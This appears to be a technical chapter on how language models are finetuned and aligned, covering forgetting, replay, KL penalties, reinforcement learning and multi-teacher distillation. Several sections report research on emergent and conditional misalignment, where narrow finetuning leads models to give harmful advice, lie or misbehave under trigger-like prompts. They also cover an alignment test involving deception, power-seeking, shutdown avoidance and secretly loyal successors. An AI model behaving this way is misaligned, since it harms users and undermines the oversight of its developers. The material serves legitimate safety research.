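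The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its answer. In models with weakened refusals, the typical separation between harmful and harmless requests at that point had shrunk to 38 per cent of its original size, compared with 87 per cent in the other models. The representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones, and the shift was largest for requests that the model complied with.

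The information therefore survived, but it had less influence on how the answer began. This fits the pattern across datasets, since Alpaca's examples train a model to start helping at once with almost any kind of request. The probe is limited evidence because it can detect information that the model doesn't use, and because the same position also lost some information about an unrelated property, the length of the request. But only the loss of information about harmfulness closely followed the change in refusals.

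### Emergent misalignment

Weakened refusals matter only when a user asks for something harmful. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow finetuning made a model volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, describes the experiment again. Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users in the data hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The finetuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, using "alignment" in the broad sense.

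Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and it mattered that the assistant had added the flaws without telling the user.

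The rate of misaligned answers varies with the model and the data. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rate of about 20 per cent for GPT-4o after training on insecure code, and about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1. These figures come from questions chosen to reveal the problem, so they don't estimate how often users would meet it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that among the models first tested, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model. Other data can have a larger effect than code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the rate for Llama 3.3 70B from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

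In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, careers, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect, even though a reward contains far less information than a written answer.

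Wang and colleagues' evidence suggests that this misalignment is not just another case of lost safety training. They repeated the SFT experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, and that finetuning on bad answers makes those characters more likely. A small calculation shows why a few examples might have a broad effect. Suppose a model acts as a malicious character 0.1 per cent of the time, and such a character is 50 times as likely as the normal assistant to hide a flaw in code. By Bayes' rule, one example of hidden flaws would raise the malicious character's share to 4.8 per cent, and a second would raise it to 71 per cent. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, both characters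 would supply it, so the example provides almost no evidence about which one is writing. Gradient descent doesn't perform this calculation, but the analogy accounts for the difference between the two datasets with insecure code.

To look for such characters, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into millions of features. The feature that best controlled misalignment responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the finetuned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

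This doesn't explain why a model learns more than how to write bad code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that the broad solution is easier for training to find than the narrow one because it takes a smaller change to the weights. Similarly, training changed a shared weight in the toy model because the loss didn't penalise the change.

### Replaying earlier data

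Replay means mixing earlier or general data into the new training set. It adds the missing term to the loss, as training on both questions did in the toy model. OpenAI's use of pretraining text and the fixed share of general instructions in Ruyi2's domain training were both examples of replay.

Replaying pretraining data can also help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) pretrained models with 150 million weights on web text and finetuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They kept the total amount of training constant, so more replay meant a shorter pretraining run. Mixing the right share of web text into the finetuning stage lowered the loss on new text from the target field. The improvement was equivalent to having up to 1.87 times as much target data, though only 1.09 times as much for code. Replay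 helped most when pretraining had included little or none of the target data.

They confirmed this with 8-billion-weight Llama 3 models. Replaying general instructions raised accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5 per cent, and replaying general web text raised accuracy on questions in Basque by 2 per cent. Meta hasn't released Llama's training data, so they used public datasets instead. One plausible reason for the gains is that general text makes the model less likely to memorise a small target set, as it did in the tests of specialized pretraining.

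Replay requires extra training. If a fraction $\rho$ of the steps uses replayed data, training on the same amount of target data takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, which is 1.33 times as many when $\rho$ is a quarter and twice as many when it is a half. Replay also protects only what its data cover. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, replaying old biographies only partly protected the old facts.

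Mixing in good data is a less reliable defence against emergent misalignment than it appears on standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, a model whose training data was 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. The model had learned to misbehave in contexts that resembled the bad examples, which the researchers call conditional misalignment.

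It also appeared in one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for legitimate purposes behaved well on plain questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question was presented as class material.

### Penalties, LoRA and smaller steps

Instead of adding data, a developer can penalise change directly:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary finetuning loss, the divergence is between the model in training and its frozen starting point, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra computation is small, and with LoRA the developer doesn't even need a second copy of the model, because switching off the added matrices recovers the original.

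Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this penalty with replay and other defences. They finetuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, and harmful legal, medical and security advice. To see whether the defences also blocked useful learning, they trained the model on two harmless tasks. One was algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, and the other was answering questions in Faroese. The first two columns are averages over the four harmful datasets:

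| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Incoherent answers (%) | Swapped operators: correct (%) | Faroese: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| 5% replay, random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 28.5 | 40.9 |
| 5% replay, selected examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.1 | 40.3 |
| Steering during training | 0.8 | 4.1 | 34.9 | 48.8 |

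The KL penalty removed most of the misalignment but also prevented the model from learning the swapped operators at all. The correct answers to that task are very improbable under the original model, so the penalty for giving them is high. The KL penalty did no harm on Faroese, which is closer to a real customer's task.

For the selected replay, Kaczér and colleagues chose general examples that several deliberately misaligned models predicted much less well than the aligned model did. The method in the last row adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that the weights don't have to move that way to fit the data. It had the lowest misalignment but failed badly with reinforcement learning. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on school mathematics from 66 to 91 per cent, but with steering, accuracy stayed at 66 or fell to 38, depending on the steering strength. With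 5 per cent replay, it reached 91. Most of these scores come from single runs, and the misalignment tests didn't include prompts designed to reveal conditional misalignment, so the replay rows may understate misalignment.

A penalty's effect also depends on what it measures. Penalising changes in the model's internal activations, instead of changes in its output probabilities, left misalignment at 18.8 per cent.

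LoRA restricts the update itself. In Cao and colleagues' tests on instruction-style data, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7 per cent of harmful requests before finetuning, 34 to 59 per cent after LoRA finetuning, and 54 to 84 per cent after full finetuning. Qwen3 8B started at 3.1 per cent and rose to 23 to 34 per cent with LoRA and 41 to 71 per cent with full finetuning. LoRA therefore reduced the damage but was far from preventing it. The two methods also used different learning rates, and the comparison doesn't show whether they learned the new task equally well. Even a very small update can do a lot of harm. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a rank-1 LoRA applied to a single matrix caused emergent misalignment.

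A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, so the model changes less in a given number of steps. It also learns more slowly, and training longer to compensate may bring back much of the forgetting. Like early stopping, a low learning rate mainly lets the developer choose how much old ability to give up for new ability.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning seems to offer a better trade-off between learning a new task and keeping old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, with no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO had hardly lowered the benchmark scores,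 while SFT had lowered them substantially. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in those scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that a task usually has many correct answers. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning reweights the answers that the model already gives. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B, A ends up at 0.75 and B at 0.25. The KL divergence from the original model is then $-\log 0.4 = 0.92$, the lowest possible for a model that is always correct. If an SFT dataset contains only B, the trained model is also always correct, but its divergence is $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the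 correct solution closest to the original model, a preference they call the "razor".

The KL divergence on the new task also predicted how much a model would forget. In a small image-recognition network trained to completion, it explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent. This is another reason not to expect too much from methods that only keep the weight changes small.

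Two experiments indicate that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT because of the data it uses, not because of the method itself. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues could work out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behaviour. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, they separated the effect of using the model's own answers from that of training against wrong ones. A method that only reinforced the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which used correct and incorrect answers from elsewhere, caused about as much as SFT.

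A developer can therefore limit forgetting by sampling answers from the current model and training on the good ones. This requires a way to check answers and a model that already succeeds sometimes. The experiments used small models, and nobody has fully explained why a larger divergence on one task should damage performance on others. A model that forgets little can still behave badly: Wang and colleagues' models became misaligned through reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice.

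Domain datasets usually contain somebody else's answers, however. Li and colleagues' self-specialized teachers are a way to use such data while training on the model's own text. They first train a copy of the model on the domain data. The copy's loss gives extra weight to tokens that the original model found improbable:

$$w_t = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\frac{\ell_t}{\bar{\ell}},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the original model's loss on token $t$ and $\bar{\ell}$ is its average loss over the answer. If three tokens have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, their weights are 0.55, 0.6 and 1.85. Most of the additional training therefore goes to the words and figures the model didn't know. A KL penalty keeps the copy close to the original. The copy then becomes the teacher in on-policy distillation, with a fresh copy of the original model as the student.

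| Qwen3 1.7B | Finance | General | Medicine | General | Law | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.2 | 57.8 | 63.2 | 58.1 | 69.4 | 59.3 |
| SFT | 61.5 | 50.4 | 75.8 | 51.7 | 82.0 | 53.5 |
| Self-specialized teacher | 59.5 | 55.2 | 74.2 | 56.7 | 80.1 | 58.4 |

The method lost about 2 points on each domain task and recovered about 5 points of general ability. The untrained model should have the same general score in all three comparisons, but its reported scores differ by up to 1.5 points, so small differences mean little. Results were similar on a larger Qwen3 model and two Gemma 3 models.

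In finance, having the student write the text mattered more than the refinements to the teacher. Distillation gave a general score of 55.2 on the student's own text and 52.1 on text written by the teacher. With a teacher trained by plain SFT, the score was 53.6. The procedure takes 1.7 times as many GPU hours as SFT. Li and colleagues designed it for developers who have no suitable general data, and their main comparison leaves out replay, which may provide much of the same benefit with less compute.

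### Averaging weights

A developer can also undo part of the finetuning afterwards. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the original instruct model and $\theta_1$ for those of the finetuned one, the merged model has weights

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1.$$

In the toy model, finetuning on the new question changed the weights $(a, b, c)$ from $(1, 1, 1)$ to $(1.5, 1, 1.5)$. Averaging the two sets of weights with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives $(1.25, 1, 1.25)$. On the old question, the correct answer is 2, the finetuned model gives 2.5, and the merged model gives 2.25. On the new question, the correct answer is 3 and the merged model gives 2.5. Both errors are halfway between their values before and after finetuning, but the squared errors are closer to the better of the two values. On the old question, merging reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.0625, which removes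 three quarters of the damage. On the new question, finetuning reduced the squared error from 1 to 0, and the merged model's is 0.25, so merging keeps three quarters of the improvement.

Real networks aren't this simple, and averaging can fail, particularly if the two models' weights have moved far apart. But averaging requires no further training, and a developer can test several values of $\lambda$ in an afternoon. Doll and colleagues merged their German medical models this way to keep them responsive to requests.

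Merging restores the original model's behavior, both good and bad. For example, when Liu and colleagues merged by halving the last stage's update, the model regained a leaning which that stage had reversed.

### Repeating the preference stage

The remaining option is to accept the damage from domain training and run preference training again afterward. Developers who start from someone else's instruct model rarely have its original preference data, so they need a substitute. A second preference stage can also weaken the domain skills, which is another alignment tax.

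Repeating preference training after domain finetuning may not restore the original behaviour, because the KL penalty ties the result to the new starting point. Suppose that before preference training a model refuses a certain kind of harmful request half the time, refusals earn 2 points more reward, and the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.5. The optimal refusal rate under preference training is then 98 per cent. If domain finetuning later cuts the rate to 1 per cent and the developer repeats the preference stage with the finetuned model as the reference, the same reward raises the optimum to only 36 per cent. Using the original instruct model as the reference would avoid this, but would also pull the model away from what it learned about the field.

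Emergent misalignment looks easy to repair by further training. Wang and colleagues gave the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code 35 steps of SFT on secure code, with four examples per step, and misaligned answers almost disappeared. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned, although the model still wrote insecure code more often than after training on secure code.

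Dubiński and colleagues tested such a repair with prompts that resembled the original bad data. After SFT on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the system prompt asked for Python strings, the rate was 0.41 per cent, about ten times higher. That is still far below the rates in models trained on mixed data, so training on good examples afterwards seems to work better than diluting the bad ones. But a developer who tested only ordinary questions would have missed the remaining misalignment.

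## Cases that fit more than one stage

To repair emergent misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues used SFT on ordinary helpful conversations. The purpose was alignment, but the data and loss were those of instruction finetuning. Many other kinds of training are similarly hard to place, because the stage depends on the criterion used, such as purpose, data or loss.

### Four tests

One can classify training by its data, its loss, its place in the sequence or its intended effect. For InstructGPT's RLHF, all four tests agree. The data were rankings of answers, the reward came from a model fitted to those rankings, the training came last, and OpenAI wanted answers that people would prefer. In the following cases the tests disagree:

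| Case | Data | Loss | Place | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' answers to patients | Domain | No verdict | Instruction or domain | Domain or alignment |
| Refusals in instruction data | Instruction | No verdict | Instruction | Alignment |
| Preference pairs about mathematics | Domain or preference | Preference | Preference | Domain |
| RLVR on formatting constraints | Instruction | No verdict | No fixed place | Instruction |

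Suppose a hospital has physicians answer 5,000 questions from patients and uses the pairs for SFT. The data come from one field, which suggests domain finetuning. The loss doesn't identify the stage, because SFT can be used in any of them. If the hospital starts from an instruct model, the pairs teach it a specialty. If it starts from a base model, they are also the model's first training in answering requests, and the model would probably begin to answer questions on other subjects, as Hewitt and colleagues' models did after training on poems. The intended effect depends on why the hospital chose physicians. It may have wanted medically accurate answers, or it may have wanted the model to learn how a good doctor breaks bad news, which is alignment in the broad sense.

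Training a model on refusals in instruction data is like the rest of instruction finetuning except in its purpose, which is alignment. About 5 per cent of the SFT examples for Olmo 3's Instruct models concern safety. The 32-billion-parameter model's safety score was highest after SFT, but a developer who thought alignment started with DPO might leave such examples out.

Preference pairs about mathematics use an alignment method to improve an ability. Olmo 3's preference data contains slightly more pairs about mathematics (27,089) than about safety (26,671), according to a breakdown reprinted in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026).

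RLVR can train a model to follow formatting constraints, with a program checking, for example, that an answer has exactly three bullet points. The data and purpose of this training are those of instruction finetuning. The algorithm, often GRPO, works equally well with a reward model's scores, so it doesn't show which stage the training belongs to. The training also has no fixed place in the sequence, since Olmo 3 received it after DPO, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues also applied it to a Qwen base model that had received no other finetuning.

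The loss is the least useful test because it clearly identifies the stage in only one of the four cases. Intended effect is the most useful because it distinguishes between uses of the same data for different aims. But training often has effects that the developer didn't intend. For example, training on WildChat conversations changed models' political stances in *Value Drifts*, and Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs made the model more sycophantic.

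### Question-and-answer data before finetuning

Midtraining moves part of instruction finetuning into pretraining. Near the end of the run, the developer raises the share of code, mathematics and worked problems in the training text, often adding questions and answers as well. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a typical schedule. The model trained on 22 trillion tokens of general text, then on 4 trillion tokens with more code and about 5 per cent synthetic reasoning data, and finally on 1 trillion tokens meant to extend the length of text it could handle. The synthetic reasoning data came to about 200 billion tokens, whereas Tice and colleagues' entire SFT stage, which used Olmo 3's instruction data, ran for about 4 billion.

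In midtraining, a question with its answer is treated like any other document. There is usually no chat template, and the loss includes the question's tokens as well as the answer's, so the model learns to write such questions as well as answer them.

Tice and colleagues used midtraining in this way for their own models. They included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions with answers among the 50 billion midtraining tokens to make the models familiar with the format of their tests. They then repeated the questions in chat format during SFT. This midtraining is pretraining by its loss and its place in the training sequence, although its data resemble those of instruction finetuning.

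The label "base model" is less informative when the pretraining data includes exercises. If a recent base model answers questions well with a short prompt, the ability may come from a few billion tokens of exercises near the end of pretraining rather than from ordinary web text. Researchers who compare a base model with its finetuned version would then credit pretraining with abilities that came from something close to instruction data.

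### Alignment Pretraining

Tice and colleagues moved alignment even earlier. They tested whether training a model on many stories and articles about dangerous AI makes it more likely to behave that way. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on the ordinary text. They trained another after using a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. Two others had the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faced a high-stakes situation. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

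The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new model loyal to its developers' specification or secretly loyal to its own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. All the models then had the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's data. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned option, in per cent, without a system prompt after finetuning:

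| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model: covered questions | Base model: other questions | After SFT and DPO: covered questions | After SFT and DPO: other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
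| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

Adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the benefit carried over to questions that the documents didn't cover. After finetuning, the model given good examples throughout pretraining still chose the misaligned option 21.7 percentage points less often than the ordinary model on the covered questions.

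The rows marked "at the end" come from models trained on an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half synthetic documents and half replayed text. This used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding them throughout, and the finished models with good examples scored almost as well. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing base model.

The results for bad behaviour are harder to explain. When the documents appeared throughout pretraining, the finished model chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it well. But when the documents came at the end, the finished model did worse than the ordinary one, so timing seems to matter as well as content.

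There was also little reason to expect SFT and DPO to change these answers, because Olmo 3's safety data mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information or toxic text, whereas the test is about deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. Finetuning even raised misalignment in the models with good examples. Preference training aimed at the situations in the test might have erased the differences between the models. The released 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 scored 15.2 per cent on the covered questions without any added documents. A model can therefore get a low score without special documents about AI, but this doesn't refute the main result, because the released model differs from the others in several ways, including much more pretraining.

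There are other reasons for caution. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts about AI safety, so even the questions without matching documents resemble those with them. Each condition had only one training run, and none of the models was trained with RLVR. The added documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points and didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment. Documents written as long stories about virtuous AI worked much less well.

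This training is pretraining by its loss and its place in the sequence, and its documents look like domain material because they cover a single subject. Only its intended effect identifies it as alignment.

### DeepSeek-R1 returns to SFT after reinforcement learning

Other developers have kept the familiar methods but changed their order. DeepSeek-R1's training alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning. Lambert describes four steps, which followed an experiment in which DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning directly on a base model to make R1-Zero:

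1. SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning examples, which DeepSeek sampled from R1-Zero and filtered heavily.
2. RLVR on reasoning problems until the scores stopped improving.
3. SFT on the 800,000 examples from rejection sampling, which mixed reasoning with general requests.
4. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning problems, which programs checked, and general requests, which reward models scored.

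Much of the general instruction data therefore came after a large run of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The last step combined preference training with more reasoning problems. The place test fails here because SFT occurs twice, in step 1 to prepare the model for reinforcement learning and in step 3 to make a reasoning specialist useful for other requests.

Training after pretraining also now takes a large share of computing power. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing power. Pretraining's estimated share fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to 7 per cent in late 2026, while the share for later training rose from 5 to 55 per cent.

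### Training specialists in parallel

With this much reinforcement learning, the order of the domains becomes a problem, since training on one can damage what the model learned from another. Since MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026, several developers have instead trained separate specialists and combined them by multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the basic version:

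1. The developer finetunes a base model on a broad set of requests and answers, then makes a copy for each domain.
2. Each copy has reinforcement learning in its own domain. Programs might check the answers in mathematics, for example, and run tests on the code in software engineering. The runs are independent, so different teams can work on them at the same time. The finished specialists become teachers, and their weights no longer change.
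3. Another copy of the finetuned model, the student, answers prompts from all the domains. A program sends each answer to the teacher for that domain.
4. The teacher processes the student's answer without writing one of its own. At every token, it computes the probability that it would have given to the student's choice.
5. Training makes a token more probable if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less probable if the teacher gave it a lower one.

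A token's advantage is the same difference of logarithms as in on-policy distillation from a single teacher. Suppose the student gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The advantage is 0.470 when the student writes "yes" and −0.916 when it writes "no". The average over the student's choices is −0.223, which is minus the KL divergence between the student and the teacher. MOPD therefore minimises

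$$\sum_{d} w_d\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in d}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_d(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_d$ is the teacher for domain $d$, and $w_d$ is the domain's weight in training.

This is closely related to RLHF. The RLHF objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the best policy for the given reward. If a specialist had reached this best policy through RLHF, distilling it into the student would have the same target as RLHF. MOPD trains the student toward that target differently, and allows a different target for each kind of prompt.

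Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with other ways of combining domains, using a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. The scores show how much of each specialist's improvement over the SFT model the combined model kept, in per cent:

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software repairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on all domains mixed | 89 | 91 | 84 | 88 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 57 | 98 | 78 | 78 |
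| SFT on the specialists' answers | 81 | 101 | 65 | 82 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40 | 33 | 25 | 33 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 72 | 100 | 84 | 86 |
| MOPD | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 |

In the sequential run, the model was trained on instruction following, then mathematics, then software. Its accuracy in mathematics fell during the software stage, but it kept its ability to follow instructions through both later stages. MOPD's lead over mixed training is less certain. Most of it comes from software repairs, where MOPD scored 50.4 per cent and mixed training scored 48.8 per cent, a difference of eight problems out of 500 in a single evaluation.

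Ma and colleagues also report that MOPD needed far fewer training samples than mixed reinforcement learning, but their count excludes the 150,000 to 175,000 samples used to train each specialist. The greater practical benefit may be organisational, since a team can restart a failed mathematics run without affecting the other domains.

Instruction following is another domain here, alongside mathematics and software. The model learns to answer requests in general during the shared SFT, and RLVR then trains one specialist to follow exact constraints.

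### What the student can learn from its teachers

The shared starting point matters a great deal. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen3 model from outside the pipeline, the student's score on AIME 2025 ended at 45.6 per cent, about where it had started, compared with 51.5 per cent under the original specialist. When the loss instead used the outside teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position, the score fell to 0.9 per cent. The larger model's probabilities differed too much from the student's, so most of its feedback marked the student's tokens as unlikely without providing a workable alternative.

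Nvidia had a milder form of this problem. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes more than ten teachers, several of which had their own SFT data. Before distillation, Nvidia gave the student a small amount of SFT on data from the teachers' training to bring it closer to them. On GDPVal, a test of office work, the student scored 28.9 before distillation, and afterwards 46.7 with this warmup and 35.3 without it. The teacher scored 49.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, the warmup made almost no difference, and two rounds of MOPD closed only 17 per cent of the gap between student and teacher.

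Nvidia's explanation is that the teacher had learned new ways of reasoning from large amounts of extra data, and the student seldom generated anything similar for the teacher to score highly. Other methods that train a model on its own answers have the same limitation.

Domains can also compete within the distillation stage. *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that students absorbed some domains much better than others even when every prompt went to the right teacher. One reason is that the loss is summed over tokens, so domains with longer answers count for more. If chat and mathematics have equal numbers of prompts, but chat answers run to 500 tokens and mathematics answers to 9,500, mathematics supplies 95 per cent of the training signal. With its next model, Nvidia noticed that some scores peaked within a few steps and then fell. It split the distillation into two rounds, with the quickly improving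 domains mostly in the first (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

Developers disagree about how much of a teacher's distribution to use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because feedback on the chosen token alone was noisy and often made training unstable. Nvidia tried matching more of the distribution for Nemotron 3 Ultra and found no benefit. The teachers' starting points may explain the difference, since Ma and colleagues got similar results from two versions of the loss as long as the teachers came from the student's own SFT model.

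### Where the 2026 pipelines put each stage

The reports use similar names for considerably different arrangements. MiMo-V2-Flash follows the basic version, with safety alignment as one of the specialist domains. Its shared SFT still involves some domain training, because Xiaomi's earlier specialist models generated the answers.

DeepSeek V4 has no comparable shared instruction stage. Each specialist goes through its own SFT and then reinforcement learning with GRPO. Distillation replaces the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for its previous model. For requests without checkable answers, the model being trained also scores answers against written criteria, so preference judgements are part of the specialists' reinforcement learning.

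GLM-5, from February 2026, fits the label less well because alignment is still a late stage of its training. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists it with Kimi K3 among the models that use MOPD, but *GLM-5* (2026) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, then reinforcement learning on agent tasks, and then a general stage for "human-style alignment". Distillation comes at the end and restores abilities that the later stages had weakened.

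The place of RLHF in Nvidia's training changed quickly. In April 2026, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) described RLHF as a separate stage after RLVR, which is close to the traditional order. By June, Nemotron 3 Ultra had a chat teacher trained with RLHF, in parallel with teachers for software, search, office work and other tasks. Nemotron 3.5 Super, from October, combines RLHF and RLVR in a shared run before most of the specialists branch off, then trains an "alignment teacher" with more RLHF. This teacher received 20 per cent of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30 per cent in the second.

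The same report makes the data test harder to apply. Nvidia built a set of questions about companies' financial filings, had strong models solve them with search tools, and assigned each question to SFT or reinforcement learning based on its difficulty, so one set of domain questions supplied two kinds of training. The smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning did not use MOPD, but the method is still spreading. *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) describes SFT followed by distillation from four specialists, and Lambert says that OpenAI's latest GPT models use the method too.

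In most of these pipelines, domain training comes after general instruction finetuning and runs in parallel with preference training. "Domain" now usually refers to a kind of task, such as repairing software or searching the web, and the training is reinforcement learning on that task. A hospital that wants a model to know German medical vocabulary would still need something like continued pretraining.

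### Using the three purposes to choose data

The three-stage picture is best defended as a division of purposes. A developer needs to teach a model the field, train it to follow requests, and train it to choose well between possible answers. Each purpose requires different data, whatever loss or order the developer uses. Nvidia's separate teachers for chat, instruction following and office work support this view, because they are divided by purpose. They also show that three categories may be too few, and that the categories overlap. Nvidia trained one teacher for both instruction following and factual accuracy, and added RLHF data to keep its answers helpful.

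The division is useful for diagnosing faults. Suppose the hospital's model writes a discharge letter with the wrong dose. The developer can put the ward's protocol in the prompt and try again. If the dose is now correct, the model probably lacked the fact, and retrieval or domain training should help. If the model had the protocol but did not follow an instruction to list every drug, it needs training on such instructions. If the developer samples 20 letters and some are clear and accurate but most are vague, the developer can collect comparisons between them and use preference training.

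A developer can respond to false answers by adding facts or by teaching the model when not to answer. Nemotron 3 Ultra improved greatly through the second approach. Its score for avoiding false statements on a test of factual knowledge was 4.8 after SFT, 46.3 after RLVR and 78.7 after distillation, which included a teacher that had been rewarded for abstaining when uncertain. But a hospital that needs the model to give a dose still has to provide that fact.

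The stages' purposes are more useful for deciding what data to add than for finding the cause of a fault. If the letters flatter patients, the cause may be the preference pairs, SFT answers copied from another company's model, or an earlier set of documents. To find out, the developer has to test the checkpoints from before and after each stage.
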